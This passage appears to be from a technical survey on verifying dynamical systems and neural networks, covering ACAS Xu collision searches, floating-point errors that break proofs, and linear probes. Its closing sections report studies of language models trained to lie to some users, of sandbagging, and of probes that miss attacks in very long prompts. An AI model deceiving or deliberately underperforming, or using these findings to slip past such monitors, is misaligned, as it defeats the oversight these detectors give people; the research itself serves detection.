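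Flow*, the tool that got no result for the water tank, works on nonlinear equations directly. It approximates them with high-degree polynomials and tracks the error. Abate and colleagues compared it with their own procedure on six models. The last column shows how much of their procedure's running time went to computing the reachable states of the finished surrogate.

| Model | Flow* on the equation | Surrogate, whole procedure | Surrogate, reachable states only |
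|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 s | 215 s | 1.8 s |
| Steam governor | 62 s | 219 s | 0.5 s |
| Exponential | error grew too large (1,034 s) | 308 s | 3.3 s |
| Water tank | no result | 49 s | 0.05 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | no result | 19 s | 5.5 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | no result | 59 s | 5.1 s |

The last three models are called "non-Lipschitz" because they contain roots whose slope grows without limit. On these and on Exponential, the surrogate gave a proof where Flow* gave none, which is the best argument for using it. On the jet engine, the surrogate wasn't worth using, because checking it took longer than checking the equation, even without counting the time needed to build it.

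The steam governor is in between. A surrogate can be reused for further questions about the same region, so most of the 219 seconds are spent only once. If later questions took about as long as the first, the surrogate would be quicker overall from the fourth question on.

For the three models with no infinite slopes, certification took most of the time, for example 194 of the 215 seconds for the jet engine. Edwards and colleagues found the same problem when they extended the water tank model to four variables and then to six, keeping only one nonlinear term. Certifying the piecewise-linear surrogate took an average of 0.05 seconds with one variable, 9 seconds with four and 323 seconds with six. Computing its reachable states over a one-second horizon took 0.26 seconds even with six variables.

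That last figure is weak evidence of safety, because the six-variable surrogate is crude. Its error bounds add up to 1.30, an average of more than 0.2 per variable, although no rate of change in the model is larger than 1. Edwards and colleagues did not choose any bad states or try to prove that the tank avoids them. They found a way to tighten such a surrogate with little computation. After proving the overall bound, they use the solver to try to prove a smaller one for each region separately. Where that fails, the overall bound still holds.

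### Certifying larger networks

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, made certification much faster by applying the same technique to the original equation. They divide the domain into boxes and, in each box, replace f with its tangent at the centre (a plane, if there are two variables) plus a proved bound on the error. The solver then compares only piecewise-linear functions, so they can use a tool designed for neural networks instead of dReal.

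A failure this tool reports may be a false alarm caused by the tangent, so the program checks it against the true equation and splits the box if necessary. If the error really is too large, the program marks the box as uncertified and moves on to the others. Processors can work on different boxes at the same time.

On an eight-core desktop processor, the method certified a network with three layers of 64 neurons for the water tank in 0.56 seconds, compared with 459 seconds for dReal. For a spacecraft model with seven variables, it took 94.5 seconds, while dReal had not finished after an hour. The seven-variable result would have been infeasible with an even grid.

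These timings cover only certification, not the computation of the surrogate's reachable states. Larger networks can also have far more regions. A single layer of 64 neurons can divide a seven-dimensional space into as many as 700 million regions. Trained networks usually have far fewer, but a hundred is still a low limit. Faster certification may therefore shift the bottleneck to computing reachable states.

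Certifying boxes separately also leaves something useful after a partial failure. Mathiesen and colleagues tested a network that predicts the next 50 states of a simple system. Although its mean squared error on held-out data was only 0.002, the program found 29 states from which a prediction was off by more than the permitted 0.1. It certified 99.03 per cent of the domain, so an engineer could rely on the network there and keep the system out of the rest.

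### What tools handled in 2026

When Abate and colleagues wrote their paper, the largest model in the nonlinear ARCH competition had seven variables. Six tools took part in 2026, and none used a neural network as a surrogate. On several problems, though, the tool CORA still used linear pieces. It applied on-the-fly hybridisation, fitting a linear rule around the current set of states at each short time step and adding the error as a disturbance.

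In the enzyme model, seven variables each start within a set distance of a central value, and the question is whether one of them can pass a limit within 20 units of time. When that distance was 0.05, CORA needed 17 seconds with linear rules. When it was 0.1, CORA had to switch to polynomials and took 248 seconds. A straight line fits a curve less well over a larger set of states. JuliaReach, which uses polynomials throughout, took about a second in both cases.

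CORA had more difficulty with two coupled oscillators. Its developers split the starting set into 13 parts and added artificial borders by hand to shrink the reachable set, because otherwise the error would have grown out of control. CORA took 571 seconds, compared with 0.4 for JuliaReach. So for smooth equations of this size, a good nonlinear tool can make linear pieces unnecessary. For the enzyme model, a third tool, PRoTECT, searched for a *barrier certificate* instead of computing reachable states. A barrier certificate is a function whose value can't move from the safe range to the unsafe range along any trajectory. PRoTECT found one in 4.4 seconds, and the resulting proof holds for all time.

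Verification times are not always comparable, because the tools sometimes verify different versions of a problem. In the car benchmark, the vehicle has to follow a planned path without hitting anything, despite disturbances that can change at any moment. JuliaReach verified this in 32 seconds and CORA in 152. But Geretti and colleagues explain that JuliaReach cannot represent changing disturbances, so its developers assumed that each disturbance keeps a constant, unknown value. JuliaReach's proof therefore leaves out some of the benchmark's behaviour that CORA's proof covers.

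### The equation and the object

As with the tank, every error bound here measures the distance to a written equation. This matters in the heat benchmark, whose 125,000 variables are the temperatures at a grid of points in a solid block. The task is to find the highest temperature at the centre. Althoff and colleagues give the answer as 0.0116 for that grid and 0.0297 for a coarser grid of 1,000 points. A tool can prove either figure to within about 0.0001, even though both grids describe the same block.

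An error bound can also be measured against another learned model. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the Lorenz equations, a well-known chaotic system, and then trained a network with 67,000 parameters to imitate it. Certifying that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.6 took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. The proof does not bound either network's error relative to the Lorenz equations.

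The car's equations include errors in the position sensors, the steering and the acceleration, each within a stated range, and CORA's proof covers every combination of these errors. Measurements are needed to determine whether a real car on a wet road stays within those ranges.

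## What proofs about neural networks leave out

The networks that Abate and colleagues trained were surrogates for an equation. Other networks are part of the real system, such as one that steers an aircraft, and people want to prove something about the network itself. A network made of ReLU neurons is already piecewise-linear, so it doesn't need hybridisation first. But the proof still describes a simplified version of the system in use. It usually leaves out the aircraft, and it treats the network's arithmetic as exact, although a real computer rounds.

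### Why ReLU networks became the standard case

Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 3, and two ReLU neurons, and computes

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 1)$$

When x is below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on, and the output is x. Above 1, both are on, and the output is 2 − x. A straight piece is highest at one of its ends, so we can prove that the output never exceeds 1 by checking the ends of the three pieces. The outputs there are 0, 0, 1 and −1, so the claim is true. With more inputs, the pieces are many-sided regions, and a standard method called linear programming finds the highest output in each. A network of smooth neurons can't be divided into a finite list of linear cases.

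A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 on/off patterns, or about 10^90, so verifiers start with an over-approximation instead of checking each pattern. If a neuron's weighted sum z is between −1 and 1, its output is between 0 and (z + 1)/2, and a verifier can quickly pass straight-line bounds like these through the whole network. If the final bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case and computes tighter bounds for each. Once it has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is linear and needs no approximation, so the method always gives an answer given enough time.

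Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that most proposed verification methods assume a special class of network, typically ReLU networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 25 families of networks used to test verification tools, and 22 of them use ReLU neurons or a close variant.

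Researchers also change networks to make them easier to verify. One family in the competition consists of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. Its designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60 per cent of images correctly. Another family concerns the stability of a small drone under a neural controller, with the drone's equations of motion replaced by a ReLU network trained to approximate them. A stability proof for that model would apply to the original equations only with a bound on the approximation error.

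### An aircraft system in 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it takes in the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft, the intruder, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then gives one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed).

Its designers first computed the best advisory for each situation from a mathematical model of encounters and stored the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version of the table takes up more than two gigabytes, while recent flight computers have about half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small ReLU networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of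 the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. The networks are surrogates for the table, but the designers chose them for their size rather than for how easily they can be checked.

They were also small enough to verify, and they became the field's standard test. Researchers usually check them against ten properties. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes these as requirements that any input from a certain region give an output in a certain safe set. One property requires the network to recommend a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This is a *single-output property* because it concerns one run of one network. It doesn't specify which way to turn or prevent the next advisory from reversing the turn a second later.

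Breaking a single-output property isn't always dangerous either. Another of the ten covers an intruder that is far away and much slower, and requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the highest score, which in these networks marks the worst option. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks break this rule. Breaking it may lead to an unnecessary turn, but not necessarily to a collision.

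Whether the aircraft collide is a *closed-loop* question. Each advisory changes the drone's path, which changes the next input and often which network runs next. Answering it requires analyzing the whole sequence, including the motion of both aircraft.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the full loop is safe under assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart and counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

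They also rounded the state before passing it to the network, at first to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Every situation within one rounding cell then produces the same input, so running the network once gives its advisory for the whole cell. The method doesn't require reasoning about individual neurons and would work on any kind of network. Only the network's input is rounded, and the aircraft still move smoothly.

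The search then runs backwards in time:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups, each with a narrow range of positions, speeds and headings and a particular last advisory. With the coarse rounding there are 1,267,200 groups.
2. For one group, calculate where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, by undoing the turn that the last advisory caused.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states. Keep the states where a network would have given that advisory, and discard the rest, because they don't lead to this collision.
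4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in this group. If the search gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found an encounter that ends in a collision.

Searching backwards helps because collisions take up a small part of all possible situations. The calculation in step 2 is also exact, because Bak and Tran describe each aircraft by its position and the two components of its velocity, and a steady turn follows a linear rule in these variables. Every collision the search finds can therefore happen in the rounded system. The original system doesn't round its inputs, so Bak and Tran replay each collision on it. They halve a rounding step and search again if the aircraft miss each other.

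The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and when Bak and Tran replayed these early cases on the original system, the aircraft collided there too. In one, the drone was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get away. In another, a fast intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already clear of its path. The system turned the drone back into that path, causing a collision.

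A third collision took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passed directly behind the drone. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so at that moment its input jumped from one end of the range to the other. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. The problem would be hard to find by studying one output at a time, because each advisory might look reasonable by itself.

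Most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so the search was repeated with only fast drones. With finer rounding and drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, it covered 3.7 million groups in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it found a collision that also occurs in the original system.

### Why the collisions count for more than the proof

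The favourable assumptions make the collisions stronger evidence, because a noisy sensor or a late turn can't have caused them. Real intruders sometimes fly straight, and a collision-avoidance system has to handle those encounters as well as harder ones. The idealised encounters are therefore roughly an under-approximation of the real ones, and failures in an under-approximation carry over to the real system.

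No real sensor is perfect, though, so the argument also requires that slightly different encounters end the same way. That is likely for the first two collisions, in which the aircraft came within 309 and 254 feet of each other. It is less certain for the collision between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, in which they came within 498.5 feet, only just inside the limit.

The same assumptions make the proof weaker, because it doesn't cover an intruder that turns, a sensor error or a delayed response. It also applies only to the rounded system, which is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of the original, so it proves nothing about the aircraft unless the deployed system rounds its inputs the same way. Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half that time. They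 say standard methods could extend the analysis to the moments in between. Few drones would benefit from the proof, because 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second is around the speed of sound.

An earlier proof covered a simpler version of the system, with each aircraft at one fixed speed. It could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, but it took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved their rounded system safe at the same two speeds, with larger networks, in about a minute, but their proof did not allow for sensor errors or pilot delay.

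### What random simulation missed

Developers had originally evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, which included sensor noise and drew on how real aircraft manoeuvre. They compared the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions, as this one did when it turned the drone back into the intruder's path.

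Bak and Tran simulated encounters under their own idealised assumptions, choosing starting conditions at random from the whole permitted range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the altitude difference closing. The first set averaged 17.07 collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The second averaged 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million encounters. At least 93 of those 100 batches had no collisions, so someone who ran only one would probably have seen no sign of a problem.

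The simulations were also misleading about which speeds are dangerous. In level flight, they produced no collisions involving a drone faster than 452 feet per second or an intruder slower than 928. The backward search found level-flight collisions with a drone at 882 feet per second and an intruder at 390. An operator relying on the simulations might have concluded that a drone flying at 500 feet per second was safe.

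These figures aren't estimates of how often aircraft would collide in service, because real traffic isn't spread evenly over all speeds and directions. The networks also came from an early prototype. The study shows that these networks can fail under the stated conditions, and that a large random sample can easily miss these failures.

Proving a property of single outputs can be enough if someone has already worked out which outputs are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses this approach for a related system that gives vertical advisories. An earlier proof by other researchers had established which advisories are safe in which situations, so the remaining task is to show that the network always chooses one of them. This proves safety without a time limit. The aircraft's motion still has to be modelled correctly, but the verifier doesn't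 have to analyse it together with the network.

### Sums that depend on their order

Most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and sums as real numbers. But a deployed network uses *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. Bak and Tran ran the networks rather than reasoning about their formulas, so their results include their computer's rounding.

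The usual 64-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but not 2^53 + 1. Szász and colleagues give this example:

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

In the first sum, adding 1 has no effect because the computer rounds the result back to 2^53. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, so the result is 1. In exact arithmetic, both answers are 1.

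A network adds up thousands of products, and the order in which it adds them depends on the processor, the software and how many inputs it handles at once. When a computer splits the work among parallel processors, the order can change from one run to the next. The real-number network is therefore a surrogate for a family of slightly different programs, and the usual proofs don't account for how those programs differ from it.

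Rounding can also break properties that seem obvious from the formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in some neurons. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

### Proofs that failed when the network ran

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed early on that floating-point error can make a proof wrong. They studied *robustness*, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a set distance of a given one. They trained networks to be robust on two sets of images and used a verifier that, in theory, always either proves the claim or finds an exception. Then they looked for images where the proof only just succeeded, and ran the networks on nearby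 images using five standard implementations.

They tested 64 images on each of five implementations, or 320 cases in total. In 82 cases, they found a nearby image that the network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. The fastest implementation, which also rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

They also found that very small changes to the input made the output fluctuate irregularly, even when no neuron switched on or off. The network would be linear there in exact arithmetic, but at that scale a deployed ReLU network isn't piecewise-linear in the way the proofs assume.

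A second verifier, which uses looser bounds, avoided this mistake on the handwritten digits in the test. It verified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the borderline ones, so its looseness acted as a safety margin. That margin isn't guaranteed to be enough, and Jia and Rinard also got a wrong result from this verifier when they could choose the network. They object for the same reason to proving robustness at a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, since nobody has shown that this margin is large enough.

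Szász and colleagues explain why more careful calculation by the verifier doesn't solve the problem. Many verifiers already control their own rounding errors and correctly bound the output of the real-number network, but the deployed network may give an output outside those bounds. Even a verifier that used exact arithmetic would be proving something about the real-number network rather than the deployed one.

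Researchers tested eight well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly on a graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time, but 0.11 per cent when it handled them one at a time. Every verifier failed to detect the harmful behaviour in at least two of the four networks it was given. This matters most when the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust, because a robustness proof could then hide a deliberate fault.

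The bounds are sound if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations as the environment where the network runs. Szász and colleagues suspect that when the order is unknown, finding the worst one is computationally intractable in general. They did not propose a practical verifier that covers every environment.

The verification competition has faced the same difficulty. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample if it met the specification within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it meets the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of standard software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so the verdict in a very close case may depend on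 the software.

### Adding rounding to the certificate

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) accounts for a network's rounding without having to know the order in which the network adds numbers. The method starts from a simple robustness check. Let m(x) be the margin, the winning class's score minus a rival's, and let L be a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. If m(x) > Lε, no input within distance ε of x can make the rival win.

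That argument doesn't work for the deployed network, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore uses L only for the real-number network and bounds the rounding error separately. The new condition is

$$\hat{m}(x) - L\varepsilon - E_0 - E_\varepsilon > 0$$

where m̂(x) is the margin that the deployed network actually computes. E₀ limits how far rounding can move the margin at x, and E_ε does the same for every input within distance ε. The argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, then to the exact margin at a nearby input, and finally to the computed margin there. It involves rounding twice, which is why there are two error terms. The basic bound on each sum holds for any order of addition, though Murray's machine-checked version of the theory covers only one order.

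Murray first tested whether the simpler check, which is already quite cautious, might be safe without the correction. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, the check issued false certificates, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search of the certified test images found none at the distances people normally use. When Murray altered the networks to make rounding errors larger, the same check issued false certificates for 24, 204 and 370 ordinary test images at those normal distances. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals, and a check that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish between them.

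The corrected check rejected all the false certificates. It also certified fewer inputs, as the table shows for four of the six networks Murray tested. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from that run to tighten the error terms.

| Task | Certified assuming exact arithmetic | Certified allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
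| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The large loss on colour photographs is mostly due to the task, since a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters. The photographs have many more input values, so the numbers inside the network can be larger. Rounding errors grow with those numbers, while the permitted change to the image stays small.

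Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop, so there is little reason to ignore rounding errors for many 32-bit networks. In 16-bit arithmetic, where these errors are much larger, the method certifies nothing. The theory also doesn't cover the special instructions that some AI chips use to combine several operations, and the program that runs the checks has been tested but not proved correct.

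## Linear probes and what their accuracy shows

Without a formal definition of an attack or a lie, a detector has to learn from labelled examples. A linear probe is about the simplest detector that can do this.

For one input, let x be the activations at a chosen layer of the network, usually thousands of numbers. The probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w^{T}x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

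where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the input has the property. With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 1, and b = −1, the sum is 1 and p is 0.73. Training leaves the network unchanged and looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\,\big]$$

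where y is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the others. An example without the property adds 0.9 to this total if the probe gives it a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 if the probe gives it 0.99.

An operator who wants alarms has to choose a threshold for p. Researchers often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC near 0 means the negative scores higher in almost every pair.

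### Why the probe is linear

One reason to use a linear probe is that it is too simple to compute much itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99 per cent accurate at identifying whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

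Whose turn it is and whether that player owns a piece together determine the piece's colour. It is black if Black is about to move and owns it, or if White is about to move and doesn't. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour, so a linear probe can't derive it from them. A more powerful probe could, but its success would be weaker evidence of what the model itself had computed.

Linear probes also take very little computation. Their training loss has no false minima, so an unlucky starting point can't leave them stuck in a poor solution, as it can with a small neural network.

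The third reason is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks store features as directions in the space of activations. If a feature is stored this way, a weighted sum can read it as accurately as a more complex probe could. Image classifiers give some grounds for expecting this. Their last layer is linear, so the earlier layers have to arrange the classes so that a weighted sum can separate them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* reports that the classes become steadily easier to separate linearly from layer to layer.

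The linear representation hypothesis only slightly weakens the view that people choose linear probes solely because they are tractable. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for current language models. The weak form has plenty of support, but an experiment on one feature in one model provides little evidence about other features or models. Of the papers Lee and colleagues list, more than thirty assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools, and eleven report examples that support it.

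A linear probe can also succeed when the hypothesis that concepts have consistent directions fails. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five days, so a linear probe for "weekend" could work perfectly, even though no single direction means "one day later". *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the general point that classes can be linearly separable without the concept having a consistent direction.

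### What a high score can mean

Suppose a linear probe separates attacks from harmless requests with 99 per cent accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. This shows that the difference can be decoded from the network's activations, at least for examples like these, but not that the network uses the information, for instance when it refuses a request. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that it will detect future attacks, which might look quite different.

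According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a common error in the field is to show that a concept is linearly decodable and then report that the network computes it.

Even decoding needs care, because a probe may learn more from its labels than from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. A probe can solve this *control task* only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

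A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the control scores show that the network could have memorised most of its answers, and that the linear probe could have memorised a lot too. The first of ELMo's layers gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because it is easier to tell from the first layer which word is present.

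*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language, because it gives each word a single tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method, which gets the answers by prompting the language model, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested. But another of its tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The network probably contributes to memorising the tags, because its activations help to identify each word.

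Researchers still use control tasks, but they now tend to design them around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the control probes in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

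### Probes on networks that have learned nothing

Another check is to replace the network instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same probe to a trained network and to 100 copies with random weights. If the probe does about as well on the random copies, its accuracy on the trained network is not evidence that the network learned anything about the label during training.

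In the first experiment, probes used the activations of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable from those of the copies.

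Random networks do well because random weights scramble information without necessarily destroying it. "Wonderful" and "awful" still produce different activations, and the probe learns from the labels which is which. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model, Pythia-160m. The raw word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any layer has processed it, already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. Trained layers did somewhat better than random ones, most clearly near the end of the network.

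This test is important for claims about what a network has learned, but it matters less for a detector. A probe that catches attacks because certain words are present still catches them, although a program that looks only at the words might do as well with less compute.

### When two labels always agree

Control tasks and random networks don't show which of two closely related things a probe has learned to read. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a game. The prompt states that an access flag is set to 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value and supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model has to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

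| Who is asking | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose someone trains a "truth probe" on conversations with allies. The true value and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so a probe for the prescribed answer would have the same training data and end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. The training data therefore doesn't determine whether the result should be called a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

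Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, until it lied to rivals in every test. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs when tested for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 in all three runs. The second result shows that the truth could still be read from the model's activations, so the first probe's low score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

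The first probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the truth also means that it scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. When the two labels are rivals, every conversation that is positive for one is negative for the other, so whenever a probe ranks a pair correctly for the truth, it ranks the same pair wrongly for the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs therefore add up to one for any probe, and the 0.994 is no extra evidence about the model.

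Aliasing doesn't determine how a probe will behave with rivals. Two other models in the study learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the true value was. On those models, probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 at predicting the true value. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. With rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, a difference that testing on more conversations with allies would not have revealed.

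Nobody knows how much of the improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 came from the larger training set. The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run an equal-sized comparison. More conversations with allies couldn't have resolved the ambiguity, though, because they would have left the two labels identical. The method is also untested on longer deceptions, since the model's answers were a single token long.

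The prompt also stated the flag's value, so the second probe may just have read a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both groups could read a stated value by layer 4, but in this version it was no better than guessing up to layer 16, after which its accuracy rose to 1.000. This suggests that it was reading something the model had computed. However, no model Jayabahu tested lied reliably in this version.

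Jayabahu also tested whether the model used the information the probe read, by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations. In the model that always lied to rivals, adding the direction from the perfect truth probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version that lied because its prompt told it to, the ally-trained direction changed the answers much more than the direction that read the truth more accurately. The method pushes every answer the same way, so it can't show whether either direction carries the truth information the model uses. The results do show that how accurately a direction reads the truth is a different property from how strongly it affects behaviour.

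### Deception probes on other data

Jayabahu's 0.006 is far below the 0.96 to 0.999 that deception probes scored in a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, figures that Jayabahu doesn't dispute. But the 2025 probes were trained on pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, while the ally-trained probe had no deceptive examples in its training data.

Those labels have an ambiguity of their own, because they record whether the instruction was deceptive, which isn't the same as whether the model lied. With equal numbers of each instruction, the two labels agree in a fraction

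$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big]$$

of cases, where d_h is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and d_d how often it lies under the deceptive one. If it never lies under the first and lies 80 per cent of the time under the second, the labels agree in 90 per cent of cases. If it always obeys, they agree completely, and a probe for "told to deceive" is also a probe for "lied". Jayabahu found that such probes could still tell the instructions apart when the model's response stated no value at all and so contained no lie.

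The 2025 datasets also show how much accuracy a probe can lose on new data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on one of these datasets, in which Llama-3.1-8B plays a role that may call for deception, and tested it on three others. Two concern a model that has traded on inside information, and the third covers *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

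| Test data | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming a denial | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, first report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column shows that the activations contained the information in all three cases. The role-play probe's direction worked for role-play but not for the others. Yoo and Skapars found that the same training data contained a better direction. When they restricted the probe to 8 to 15 of the main directions in which the role-play activations vary, its scores came close to those in the right-hand column. But they used labelled test examples to choose those directions. When a language model chose them from descriptions alone, the score for the first report rose to 0.881, but the score for sandbagging reached only 0.662.

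### From short prompts to long ones

The Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues built at Google DeepMind failed on long prompts because they were trained on short ones, which take less computation to process. A standard linear probe missed 13.69 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99.13 per cent in long ones. The long prompts contained an attack surrounded by computer code and were often more than 900,000 tokens long.

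The standard probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose each token of an attack scores 10 and each harmless token scores −1. If the attack takes up 200 tokens of a 400-token prompt, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same attack gives an average of −0.998, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

Using the highest score instead of the average could help, but a long prompt also gives harmless text more chances to score highly. The table shows results for two linear probes, the researchers' chosen design, and a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that reads and judges each prompt.

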